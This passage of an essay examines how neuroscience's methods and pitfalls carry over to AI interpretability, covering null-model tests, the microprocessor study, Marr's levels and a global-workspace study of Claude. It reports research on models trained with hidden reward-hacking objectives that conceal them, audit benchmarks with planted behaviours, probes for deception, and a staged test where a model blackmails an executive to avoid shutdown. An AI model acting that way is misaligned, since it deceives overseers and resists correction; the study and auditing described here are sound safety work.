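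Méloux and colleagues deliberately left out the correction to show what a careless analysis returns, and they expect that including it would remove the correlations. It would not remove the probe's accuracy, which is real. A random layer scrambles its input but does not erase it, so "excellent" and "dreadful" still produce different activations, and a probe can learn to tell them apart. The error is to infer that the network learned to represent sentiment during training. Control tasks address the related error of crediting the network with something the probe learned.

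Méloux and colleagues cite similar results for most of the main interpretability methods. One is the attribution map, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a network's answer. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and others randomized the weights of an image classifier one layer after another, starting from the output. Some kinds of map degraded, as they should. Others, including the popular guided backpropagation, still traced the outline of the object. Such maps look convincing because people expect the outline to matter, but they would look much the same for a network that had learned nothing.

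Sparse autoencoders can also produce false findings. In 2025 Thomas Heap and others trained them on language models with random weights, then used another language model to describe the features and score the descriptions. The scores were similar to those for trained models. A random network still preserves which word it received, so it too has features that respond to a single word, and these are easy to describe. A good description therefore does not show that the model learned the feature.

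In 2026 Anton Korznikov and others left the language model intact but fixed parts of the autoencoder, such as its feature directions, at random values and trained only the rest. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of editing the model's behaviour, they scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. The usual scores therefore barely depend on whether an autoencoder has found the right directions.

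Causal methods produce false findings too. In causal abstraction, a researcher writes down a simple algorithm and looks for a mapping between its variables and the network's activations. The mapping passes if swapping activations between two runs changes the output as the algorithm predicts. Denis Sutter and others proved in 2025 that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly mild assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm. They also found mappings that scored perfectly on randomly initialized language models, even though those models cannot do the task being tested, which was to complete a sentence with the right name. Allowing only linear mappings prevents this, but then the result depends on the assumption that the network stores its variables linearly.

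Unlike the dead salmon, a random network does transform its input, so some descriptions of what it does are true. A researcher who finds a feature for the word "whale" in it can correctly claim that the activations distinguish that word from others. The results count against the stronger claims that the feature reflects something the model learned or uses.

### Testing against a null model

A null model is a comparison system known to lack the mechanism in question, such as the same network with random weights. Méloux and colleagues turn the comparison into a statistical test. They apply the whole method to the trained network and to many randomized copies, then calculate

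$$p = \frac{1 + \text{copies that score at least as high as the trained network}}{1 + \text{total number of copies}}$$

If a probe reaches 80% on the trained network and 3 of 100 randomized copies reach 80% or more, $p$ is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 copies, the lowest possible $p$ is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 are just enough for a result at the 5% level. The copies don't need to be trained, which keeps the compute manageable even for large models.

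The researchers tried this on three probing tasks, each with 100 copies.

| Property | Model | Result against the randomized copies |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | No layer significantly better |
| Part of speech | BERT | Only the middle layers better |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia, 160 million parameters | Final layers better |

For sentiment, the probes beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer, so a researcher who compared them only with guessing would have reported a strong result throughout. But failing to beat the copies doesn't show that training added nothing. The probes' advantage over the copies grew in the later layers, and a test on more than 1,000 sentences might have detected it.

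The result for places qualifies a well-known 2023 claim by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who used probes to argue that language models learn representations of space and time. In Pythia, a probe on the word embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Passing the embeddings through random blocks lowered the figure to about 38%, while passing them through the trained blocks raised it slightly. The trained blocks therefore add a little to what the probe finds, but most of it is already present in the embeddings.

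The model may still have learned geography. The randomized copies kept the trained embeddings, where training may have placed the names of nearby cities close together, so the test measures only what the blocks add to the embeddings. The test applies Rubinov's comparison with known facts to a network. It also shows how much the choice of null model matters, since randomizing the embeddings as well would test a different claim.

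Other null models suit other claims. Randomly rotating a layer's activations scrambles the individual units, so it is useful for testing whether single units are special. It doesn't change a linear probe's best possible accuracy, because the probe can learn to undo the rotation. Shuffling the labels tests whether a probe could have reached its score by chance. A partly trained version of the model can show when in training a mechanism appeared.

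Circuits need a different comparison, against random circuits of the same size. In 2024 Claudia Shi and others tested six circuits, some hand-built and some that researchers had discovered in trained models. One criterion was whether a circuit reproduced its model's behaviour better than the random circuits did. The hand-built circuits met the criteria well, while the discovered ones met them to varying degrees.

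### When several explanations fit equally well

An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the available evidence. Correcting for chance does not help when several fit, because more data would confirm all of them.

Méloux and colleagues construct a small example in which a network receives an input of 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. A researcher proposes a circuit, sets every unit outside it to zero, and checks whether the output still equals the input. A circuit containing only A passes, as does one containing only B or both. Choosing the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A and B, and no general preference for simplicity can break it because the two units are interchangeable.

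Forcing one unit to a chosen value distinguishes between the proposed circuits. The table gives the output that each one predicts when the input is 0.

| | No intervention | A forced to 1 | B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit with A only | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The real network | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both units now matches the network. An engineer who believed that A alone produced the behaviour would try to remove the behaviour by deleting A, and would fail.

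The example works because the researchers built the network and knew which units to force. In a large model, redundant routes may operate only on some inputs, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate them. Also in 2025, Méloux and others trained tiny networks on simple logical functions. Even in these, an exhaustive search found dozens of different circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and many ways to read each circuit as a set of logical steps.

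Méloux and colleagues attribute much of the instability of interpretability results to this ambiguity. If many explanations fit, a small change in the data or settings can change which one a method finds. Brain imaging showed similar instability in 2020, when 70 teams analysed the same fMRI data and disagreed about several of the nine hypotheses they tested. But those disagreements came largely from different choices in processing noisy data, so a common procedure could reduce them. In the example above, a common procedure would lead every researcher to the same wrong unit.

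Despite the ambiguity, activation patching can measure how much a given replacement changes a given output. This measurement does not establish that the mechanism resides in the patched component, because another component might have had the same effect. The mismatch between the results of tracing facts and editing them is consistent with this.

Méloux and colleagues consider several objections. One objection is that better methods will solve the problem without any new statistics. They reply that most of the improvements so far, such as smaller probes and random baselines, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time. Another is that a network runs one true algorithm and the aim is to find it. Anyone who holds this view would still need evidence that singles out that algorithm.

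Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting every explanation that fits, which is hard to do in practice. It is easy with four candidate circuits, but even GPT-2 small has too many possible sets of attention heads to test them all. Researchers could more realistically name the two or three most plausible rivals and run an experiment that would distinguish between them. Méloux and colleagues also exempt exploratory work from this recommendation because its purpose is to suggest hypotheses, but readers often can't tell from a paper whether its hypothesis came before or after the analysis.

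### Simplified descriptions on new data

Two explanations that agree on familiar inputs can disagree on new ones. Researchers often simplify a network by keeping only the few directions in which its activations vary most. Suppose one unit counts the open brackets in a piece of code, but only up to four, and a second unit becomes active only beyond four. In ordinary code the second unit hardly varies, so the simplified description omits it and still works almost perfectly. The description then fails on code with six open brackets, which the full network still handles correctly.

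Dan Friedman, Andrew Lampinen and others reported failures of this type in 2023. They trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets and simplified their internal representations, either by keeping only the main directions or by grouping similar activations. The simplified versions closely matched the originals on strings like those in training. On strings with unfamiliar structures or deeper nesting, the originals often still predicted well when the simplified versions failed.

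A test on held-out strings of the familiar kind would not have detected this. Researchers have to choose new inputs that differ in some way the description might have missed. This is difficult because whatever made them overlook a difference when writing the description can also make them overlook it when choosing inputs.

### A microprocessor as a test animal

A method that correctly finds nothing in a random network may still give wrong results on a working one. Jonas and Kording (2017) tested this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, using a chip that engineers understand completely. The MOS 6502 powered early home computers such as the Apple I, and a nearly identical version ran the Atari games console. Others had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed its wiring, so Jonas and Kording could simulate its 3,510 switching transistors and record or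 change any of them. They treated the start-up of each of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as if it were an animal's behaviour.

The researchers knew how the processor works. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and sends numbers from its registers (small temporary stores) to a unit that does arithmetic. It then saves the result and reads the next instruction. If the methods of neuroscience work, they should lead a researcher towards this description.

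To imitate lesions, Jonas and Kording forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each of three games still drew its first picture. This stopped all three games for 1,560 transistors, two games for 200, and only one game for 186. The transistors carry out basic operations, such as a step in adding two numbers, and one game happens to need some of them while starting up and another does not. A neuroscientist who saw the same result in a brain might have wrongly concluded that some cells were specific to Donkey Kong.

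The other methods also produced results that resemble published findings about brains.

| Method | What it found | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of the wiring | Several "types" of transistor | All the transistors are physically of one type |
| Tuning curves | Transistors tuned to the brightness of the latest pixel | The examples shown do not directly control brightness |
| Average activity of a region | Rhythms that differ between regions | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
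| Granger causality, which tests whether one signal helps predict another | Some real influences between parts | In one game it missed an obvious influence of the accumulator, a special register, on the other registers |
| Dimensionality reduction | Components that follow the clock and the switch between reading and writing | Both signals are real, but they explain little of the processing |

Several of these findings are true, which makes them more troubling than the salmon's active voxels. The transistors identified as necessary for Donkey Kong are in fact necessary for that game, so correcting for chance would not remove them, and a repeat of the experiment would find them again.

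Researchers disagree about how far the result applies to brains. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* treats it as a sobering lesson about interventions on the nervous system. Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that nobody knows whether the brain has a hierarchy of modules like the chip's. If it doesn't, a method that misses hierarchies may still suit brains. Jonas and Kording themselves note, among other differences, that neurons are noisy, work in parallel and receive far more inputs than transistors, and that brains can often compensate for damage. They still see little reason to expect the methods to work better on a brain.

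The experiments were also poorer than those a good neuroscientist would design, as Jonas and Kording partly acknowledge. They had the processor run games, which use many functions at once. If it had repeated a single addition instead, the lesions might have exposed the circuit that adds. They also stopped after one round of analysis, whereas a laboratory that found "Donkey Kong cells" could test more games and discover that the cells were not specific to Donkey Kong. The study is therefore strong evidence against inferring function directly from the output of these methods, but weaker evidence about what a long series of experiments with them could achieve.

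### Artificial networks as test beds

Artificial neural networks are more like brains than a processor is, and researchers can record and change them just as freely. In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) proposes using these networks to find out which of neuroscience's methods work. She and David Bau developed the case in *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding* (2023), and their abstract calls this "a much-needed test of the abilities of these tools".

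The test is fair even if the network works differently from a brain, as long as the network satisfies the method's assumptions. Lindsay compares an artificial network to another species, since a good method should be able to reveal how two species perform the same task even if they do it differently. Full access to the network also rules out some common excuses for a failed analysis, such as input from a brain region that neuroscientists did not record.

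Lindsay disagrees with Jonas and Kording about whether researchers should know the answer in advance. Knowing the answer can lead researchers towards it, so that they credit the method with what they already knew. Simple made-up test cases also favour methods that find simple mechanisms. She therefore prefers to test methods on trained networks whose workings nobody knows. The researchers use a method to form a hypothesis, derive a prediction from it, and test the prediction with a new experiment on the network.

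This guards against hindsight but not against rival explanations. In the example with two copying units, a researcher who proposed the circuit with A alone could predict that forcing A to 1 would change the output. The experiment would confirm the prediction even though the proposed circuit was wrong. Lindsay's procedure rules out rival explanations only if the researcher chooses an experiment for which they predict a different result.

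Work on artificial networks has already shown that it can be misleading to assume the most selective cells matter most. According to The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called 'neural systems understanding' explain the brain?*, Lindsay's team found units in an image network that fired only when certain objects were present, but these units had nothing to do with the network's ability to recognise things. This fits the earlier results of Morcos and colleagues.

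Researchers have also used artificial networks to check a common way of testing models of the brain. Neuroscientists often prefer the network whose activity best matches their recordings. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, asked whether such a match validates one architecture over another. They replaced the brain with a network whose architecture they knew, then tried to identify that architecture using the standard measures, including centered kernel alignment. The measures performed unevenly, and their results depended heavily on which pictures the researchers used.

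### Planted mechanisms and hidden objectives

To test methods for finding circuits, researchers can also build networks around a known mechanism. In 2023 David Lindner and others released Tracr, a program that translates a short piece of code into the weights of a transformer, so the code itself is the correct explanation. These weights don't resemble those of trained models, which may make the mechanism easier or harder to find. InterpBench, from 2024, is more realistic because its transformers are trained to implement a chosen circuit.

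Korznikov and others tested sparse autoencoders on artificial activations created from a known list of features. The autoencoders accounted for 71% of the variance in the activations but recovered only 9% of the true features. This can happen because a few strong or frequent features can make up most of the variance. Researchers who train autoencoders on a real model have no list of true features, so they usually have to rely on measures like the share of variance explained.

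A larger comparison, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, followed in 2025. Part of it tests how well methods find where a model holds a variable, such as the digit to be carried in an addition. Methods that learn a direction from labelled examples did best, and sparse autoencoder features did no better than ordinary units. Most of the benchmark's models are ordinary language models with no planted mechanism, so a high score usually means that intervening on the chosen place has the expected effect, not that the method found the only such place.

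In the tests closest to practical safety work, researchers hide an objective in the model instead of a circuit. In March 2025 Samuel Marks and others at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit flaws in the reward models that developers use to score answers during training. The model learned to do things it predicted a reward model would wrongly score highly, and to hide this when asked about it. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three teams, which had access to its weights and training data, found the hidden objective, while the fourth could only talk to the model and did not find it.

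The teams that succeeded used sparse autoencoders, but they also questioned the model and searched its training data, so their success can't be credited to interpretability methods alone. Later that year, Anthropic gave the same task to an AI agent with a set of investigative tools. The agent solved it in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when the researchers combined findings from many parallel investigations.

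A study of one hidden objective has a small sample. AuditBench, which Abhay Sheshadri and others released in 2026, contains 56 language models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. Asking the models about the behaviour directly does not reveal it. An AI agent investigated them with different sets of tools. Tools for looking inside the model sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only sent the model varied prompts and returned its answers. Some tools produced useful evidence when evaluated on their own but did not improve the agent's results, so a method's good score in such a test was a poor guide to its value in an investigation.

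The agent also found a behaviour more easily when the researchers had planted it by training the model on invented documents describing it than when they had used examples of the behaviour itself. Nobody yet knows which kind of planted behaviour, if either, resembles an objective that a model acquires without anyone planting it.

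## From an experimental effect to an explanation

Knowing which transistors Donkey Kong needs does not explain how the chip runs the game. Experiments on language models often stop at the same point. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) observe in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* that many interpretability studies locate a component that affects a behaviour and treat it as the mechanism. In the usual scientific sense, a mechanism consists of parts, their operations, and an arrangement through which those operations produce the behaviour. Ablation or patching can identify a part without showing what operation it carries out.

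Vilas and her co-authors give the example of the mismatch between tracing facts in language models and editing them. They suspect that researchers assigned the middle feed-forward layers the role of storing facts without first spelling out how the model gets from question to answer. They see a parallel in neuroscience, where researchers had long known which brain circuits process speech but understood what each region does much better once they had proposed a sequence of steps for the regions to carry out.

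### Three levels of analysis

Vilas and colleagues organise such proposals with a framework that the vision researchers David Marr and Tomaso Poggio published in 1976. It separates three questions about any system that processes information. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar proposal and illustrates the three questions with a supermarket cash register.

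| Level | Question | Cash register |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What does the system compute, and why? | It adds up prices |
| Algorithmic | How does it represent the information, and what steps does it follow? | It may use decimal, binary or Roman numerals; in decimal, it adds the last digits first and carries a 1 when needed |
| Implementation | Which physical parts carry out the steps? | Gears or silicon circuits |

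Marr argued that addition is used because it fits what people expect of a bill. Someone who buys nothing should pay nothing, the order of the goods should not change the total, and returning an item should refund its price.

A finding at one level narrows the possibilities at the others. Suppose a technician removes a part and the register then gives 32 for 27 + 15. The total is ten short, which is the error a decimal machine would make if it lost the 1 carried from the ones column. A binary machine that lost its first carry would give 40, which is two short. The technician can therefore learn something about the algorithm from the fault, but only by knowing that the machine adds and that adding involves carrying. Someone without that knowledge could conclude only that the machine needs the part to give correct totals.

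Facts about a model's architecture also constrain higher-level explanations of what it does. If theorists have proved that a transformer of a given size cannot solve a certain problem, an explanation of what that transformer does should not include solving it.

The computational level is harder to describe for a language model than for a cash register, because nobody wrote down what the model should compute. Researchers have to infer it from behaviour, and Vilas and colleagues warn that different capacities can produce the same behaviour. A classifier that separates cats and dogs from furniture may have a general representation of animals, or it may rely on the backgrounds in its training photographs.

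### Factual recall and deception

Vilas and colleagues work through the levels for factual recall. They define a fact as a subject, a relation and an attribute, such as France, capital and Paris. The task is to supply the attribute when given the other two. In their candidate algorithm, the model raises the scores of words that go with the subject, with the relation, and with both together, then adds the scores and picks the highest. A version with invented numbers and without the joint part looks like this:

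| Candidate word | From "France" | From "capital of" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| French | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Rome | 0 | 2 | 2 |

They add a level between the algorithm and the physical parts, which lists basic operations. Here the operation is a lookup. One vector detects a pattern such as "France", and a second vector paired with it adds the associated information. Feed-forward layers can do this, with the detecting vectors in their first weight matrix and the paired vectors in their second. If the hypothesis is right, researchers should find these pairs across the two matrices of a trained model but not in an untrained one.

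The account also predicts specific mistakes. Removing the contribution of "capital of" would make Paris and French tie at 3, and removing the contribution of "France" would make Paris tie with Rome. A tracing result alone predicts only that the answer will get worse. Specific predictions allow the kind of test Vilas and colleagues ask for, one that a wrong account would probably fail.

He and colleagues apply Marr's levels to deception. At the computational level, they ask what counts as lying for an AI system, what function deception serves in the model's overall behaviour, and which inputs and internal states determine whether it lies. At the algorithmic level, they ask how the model represents the true state of the world and the intention to deceive, and how it combines the two to produce an answer. At the implementation level, they ask which circuits do this and whether the representations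 are confined to certain parts of the model or spread throughout it. They think most interpretability research has addressed implementation and some has addressed the algorithm, while the computational level remains underexplored.

This neglect affects the other two levels. Training a probe for deception requires labeled examples, and the labels depend on a definition. If every false statement counts, the probe may learn to detect honest mistakes or fiction. Suppose the researcher defines lying as asserting something the model represents as false. If a model works out the true answer and then replaces it, a search for the suppressed truth could catch it. But another model might choose whichever statement serves its goal without ever working out what is true. It would mislead users just as badly, but the search would find nothing and the definition wouldn't count the statement as a lie. Discovering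 that a model uses this second algorithm would be a reason to change the definition.

### What evidence each inference needs

Hu and colleagues classify the inferences researchers make when they try to answer the kinds of questions that Marr's levels distinguish. They propose five principles, each for a step where neuroscientists or AI researchers have made mistakes. They add that every step depends on how researchers measure, so a result should hold under a reasonable change of method.

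The first principle is to treat the choice of object, whether unit, feature, circuit or population, as a hypothesis. Researchers can test it by checking the neighbouring levels, without searching every possible one. If a unit seems to perform the function, they check whether the rest of the population can perform it too. If they have found a pattern across the population, they check whether a few units would be enough.

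Next, researchers have to distinguish information the system uses from information that is only present in it. To show that the system uses the information, they need evidence that changing it changes later activity or behaviour in the expected way.

Even then, the part may matter for several reasons, so the third principle separates whether a part matters (causal relevance) from what it does (causal role). Suppose that removing one component from a language model ruins its choice between "is" and "are". The component might mark where the subject of the sentence is, encode whether the subject is singular or plural, or supply a constant signal that other components need. All three accounts predict the damage, but they predict different results if the researcher runs the model on "The keys to the cabinet" and patches in the component's activation from another sentence.

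| Proposed role | Patch from "The key to the cabinets" | Patch from "In the cabinet the keys" |
|---|---|---|
| Marks the subject's position | Still "are" | "Is", because the fifth word is now "cabinet" |
| Carries the subject's number | "Is" | Still "are" |
| Supplies a constant signal | Still "are" | Still "are" |

Research on face cells, neurons in the monkey's temporal cortex that respond to faces, took decades to get from an experimental effect to an explanation. Stimulating these cells changed what monkeys reported seeing, which established that the cells play a role in perception. In 2017 Le Chang and Doris Tsao proposed that each cell measures a face's position along one axis of variation. If so, a cell should respond the same way to two very different faces that share a position on its axis, and experiments confirmed this.

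The fourth principle concerns how the roles fit together. Li and colleagues tested this in the two halves of the mouse brain by comparing the effects of silencing one side and silencing both. In the verb example, a researcher may think that one component finds the subject, a second detects whether it is singular or plural, and a third selects the verb. Corrupting the first should then spoil the second's output, but corrupting the second should not spoil the first's. Setting the second to "plural" by hand should restore "are" even while the first is still corrupted. If it doesn't, the components are not arranged in that simple chain.

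Finally, Hu and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis across training runs, tasks and model sizes to see what stays the same. They cite work from 2024 in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly constant during training and across model sizes, although the components carrying it out changed. An explanation would pass this test if it described the algorithm, but not if it named particular attention heads. Researchers may therefore return to the first principle and choose a different object.

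Hu and colleagues support the principles with examples of past errors, but they have not compared studies that follow the principles with studies that do not. The principles also do not specify how much evidence is enough at any step, so they are more useful for identifying what a study has left open than for deciding when an explanation is complete.

### Starting from the smallest parts

Marr's approach is often called top-down because it starts with what the system computes. Other researchers start from the bottom. Vilas and colleagues cite Chris Olah's description of mechanistic interpretability as studying models "without a priori theories". Researchers using this approach break the network into its smallest elements, observe and perturb them, and build from these an account of the behaviour.

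AI researchers have good reason to study networks from the bottom up. Someone who looks for a concept chosen in advance will often find something that matches it, since different mechanisms can produce the same observation. A network may also use concepts that people have no name for. Neuroscientists similarly turned to bottom-up research because they feared that inaccurate theories would mislead them.

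Vilas and colleagues reply that nobody works without assumptions. Researchers still have to decide which components to examine, how to perturb them and which behaviours to record. Early researchers, for example, assumed that single units were the right thing to study. Even in the work on curve detectors, probably the best example of building an explanation from individual weights, researchers had already decided to look for curves. Bottom-up studies also tend to start with small networks and simple tasks, and the approach may not scale to the large models people most want to understand.

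The labels are a poor guide to what researchers do. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) describe the field as mapping low-level components to steps of an algorithm and building upward, but also write that a "top-down approach" unites its methods.

Neuroscience has tried the bottom-up strategy on a large scale. Projects to map the brain's wiring were supposed to turn low-level descriptions into explanations of cognitive abilities, but Vilas and colleagues quote the verdict that they "overpromised and underdelivered". The reasons they give are that a circuit rarely corresponds to a single function and that there are too many possible neural parts and processes to explore without preconceptions. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, an example that He and colleagues give, researchers have mapped the entire nervous system of about 300 neurons, but the map alone did not explain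 how the worm behaves.

Defenders of the bottom-up approach can fairly object that a wiring map lacks the strength and sign of each connection, which are available in an artificial network. But Jonas and Kording had their chip's complete wiring and could record every transistor, and the standard analyses still did not lead them to its design.

Wiring maps have been more informative when combined with a theory of the task. In 2024 Janne Lappalainen and others built a model of the fly's visual system from its measured wiring, then set the unknown connection strengths by training the model to detect motion. The model's neurons responded much as the real ones had in many earlier experiments. Vilas and colleagues likewise recommend studying a system's parts and its task together.

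### A theory that supplied the predictions

Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, holds that the brain contains many specialised processors that work in parallel and largely in isolation. A person becomes conscious of information when it enters a shared workspace that broadcasts it to all the processors. The person can then report it, hold it in mind and use it for new purposes. Routine processing, such as keeping one's balance, continues outside the workspace. Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux later developed a version based on neurons with long-range connections. It predicts that when a stimulus is barely strong enough to notice, activity either spreads suddenly through the cortex, which is called "ignition", or dies away.

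In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used the theory to decide what to look for in Anthropic's Claude models. They began with reportability. For each layer $\ell$, they calculated how a small change in the residual stream $h$ at one token $t$ would change the model's final layer at that token or any later one, $t'$, and averaged the result over tokens and 1,000 texts:

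$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Multiplying this matrix by the one that turns the final vector into token scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Adding a little of the "spider" direction makes the model slightly more likely, on average, to say "spider" at some point. The averaging removes effects that depend on a particular context. Gurnee and colleagues call this method the Jacobian lens. The J-space is their name for the set of activations that can be made by combining a few of these directions, usually no more than 25.

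The researchers had selected these directions only for their effect on the model's output. The theory predicts that reportable information should also respond to instructions, be used in reasoning, be available for many purposes, and play little part in routine processing.

To test how Claude Sonnet 4.5 responds to instructions, the researchers asked it to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. The lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, although the model wrote neither. Telling the model to ignore a concept also brought it into the J-space on some trials, though less often than telling it to think about the concept.

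To test reasoning, the researchers used questions with an unstated intermediate step. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to work out that the animal is a spider. When they swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest of the activation unchanged, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, these swaps redirected the answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

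This doesn't show that the J-space is special, because another part of the activation might carry the same concept, and swapping that part might work equally well. The researchers therefore found each concept's direction by a different method, split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, and swapped each part separately. They did this for the reasoning questions and for a task in which the model thought of something, such as a sport, and named it.

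| What they swapped | Naming: new item among the top five answers | Reasoning: answer follows the new concept |
|---|---|---|
| Directions from the lens | 88% | 60% |
| The concept's J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space part accounted for only about 6 to 7% of the concept's variance in the naming task and 10 to 15% in the reasoning task. The last row suggests that the remainder has most of its effect through the J-space. This experiment is the study's best evidence because it compares the J-space part with the obvious alternative, the remainder, and then blocks the remainder's effect through the J-space.

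The evidence for broadcasting is weaker. If many processes read the same representation, exchanging "France" for "China" should change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. It did in that example. Of 192 swaps involving countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 produced the expected answer, and 101 did at double strength. Most failures involved concepts, especially numbers, that the lens had detected only weakly.

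Routine processing gave the most distinctive results. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then said French when asked for the language, and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But when it only had to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. This pattern held across eight passages. The researchers found a similar pattern with the count of characters in a line, which other research had found Claude represents along a curve. No numbers appeared in the J-space while the model was only deciding where to break lines. Numbers did appear when it had to state the count, and changing them changed its answer.

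Removing the ten strongest J-space directions at each token, across a wide band of layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero but barely affected sentiment classification and multiple-choice tests. Anthropic writes in its summary for general readers that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions". That is too strong, because the model did much better on mathematics problems when it could write out the steps. The results also don't divide neatly between routine and flexible tasks. Performance on trivia questions fell sharply, although Gurnee and colleagues elsewhere count one-step factual recall as automatic. They suggest that a task could be defined as automatic if it doesn't need the J-space, but then the theory's prediction could never fail.

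In one staged safety test, the model could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, and words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-space. Removing the directions for these words, along with related directions, reduced the share of runs in which the model called the scenario a test from 71% to 3%. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. Because the intervention changed the model's behavior, it is better evidence of test awareness than a probe result. Removing an equal number of unrelated word directions would help to rule out an off-target effect.

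### What the workspace study leaves open

Anthropic published comments from seven outside researchers on the study. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) broadly accept that the model has a special set of representations, but they differ on how closely this set resembles a workspace.

Dehaene and Naccache, who helped to develop the theory, call the finding a landmark. In their first draft, they objected that Gurnee and colleagues had not shown ignition. The team then gave the model mixtures of two country names. In early layers, the activations smoothly followed the proportions of the mixture. From about 38% of the way through the model, the activations settled close to one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache now see this as evidence of an all-or-none transition, though they still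 write that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated". The result is stronger evidence than a resemblance noticed afterwards, because they had described the experiment and its expected result beforehand.

They also asked about capacity, because about 25 directions are active at once, while people can hold only three or four items in working memory. Many of the 25 were related words for the same thing. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six were present at any point, and one or two in any single layer.

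The brain's workspace also sustains its contents through loops, which a transformer lacks within a single pass. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that successive layers, and the text the model has already written, may partly make up for the missing loops. The theory also predicts specialised neurons, while the J-space shares its units with everything else the model represents.

Patrick Butlin and his co-authors, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, separate three claims. They find strong evidence for the weakest, that some representations are accessible for report and reasoning. A stronger claim is that these representations form one unified stream, with shared mechanisms by which they enter it and influence the rest of the model. The evidence for that is suggestive but inconclusive. The lens selects directions with large effects on later output, so their wide influence could partly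 reflect how the researchers chose them. The strongest claim, that the model has a workspace in the theory's full sense, also requires specialised modules that receive the broadcast, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown any.

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reproduced the core results on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He argues that any model that reasons in several steps has to store its intermediate results somewhere, and that a common format lets many circuits use them. If he is right, we would expect the spider experiment's result with or without workspace theory. He takes no strong position on the analogy and warns against reading too much into explanations that come after the results.

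One possible flaw in the reasoning experiments is that the "spider" direction might already contain some of the answer "8", so that swapping it changes the answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the answer, which counts against this. In Nanda's replication on Qwen, however, the two swaps worked about equally well for some questions, so the problem may remain in particular cases.

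None of this establishes whether the model has experiences. Gurnee and colleagues take no position, and Butlin and colleagues remain highly uncertain. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, a walkthrough that reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the results don't show whether Claude has subjective experiences. Dehaene and Naccache doubt that any separate question about experience will remain once scientists have explained how conscious information is processed.

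The larger gap in the explanation is how information gets into the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues have good evidence that the model uses the representations there, and some evidence of what they do, but have not yet explained the mechanism that selects them. A full explanation would have to identify which components write "spider" into the J-space when a question requires it, and what keeps the character count out until someone asks for it.

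## Does the transfer make research on advanced systems more rigorous?

An explanation with gaps, like the account of the J-space, can still be rigorous. Rigor depends on how well researchers have tested the claims they do make, and anyone can check four things about that:

- False positives: how often the method reports a mechanism in a system that has none.
- Replication: whether other people get the same result with new prompts, another training run or a different model.
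- Prediction: whether the explanation correctly predicts the effect of an intervention nobody has tried.
- Rival explanations: whether the researchers ran an experiment for which the rivals predict different results.

The neuroscientist Samuel Gershman explains in The Transmitter why predictions must still hold after an intervention. The drug L-DOPA relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease by raising dopamine, and can also cause headaches. A computer program might therefore predict from the headaches which patients will improve. But a painkiller that stops the headaches does not change the improvement, so the headaches do not explain it.

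The case that neuroscience makes AI research more rigorous rests on four premises:

1. Researchers in both fields face the same problems of inference.
2. Neuroscientists have found ways to expose their own errors.
3. Those ways also work on artificial networks.
4. They keep working as the networks become larger and more capable.

Vilas and colleagues defend the first two premises most directly. They argue that cognitive neuroscience is the older discipline and has already had to deal with the problems that critics now find in interpretability. Hu and colleagues, with their principles of inference, and Méloux and colleagues, with their dead-salmon tests, argue that the lessons carry over to networks. Anthropic's researchers come closest to defending the last premise, since they want internal audits to become a standard part of pre-release safety testing. Vilas and colleagues are more cautious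 about it, writing that most interpretability research assumes, without guarantees, that its strategies will scale beyond toy problems.

### Shared problems and unequal access

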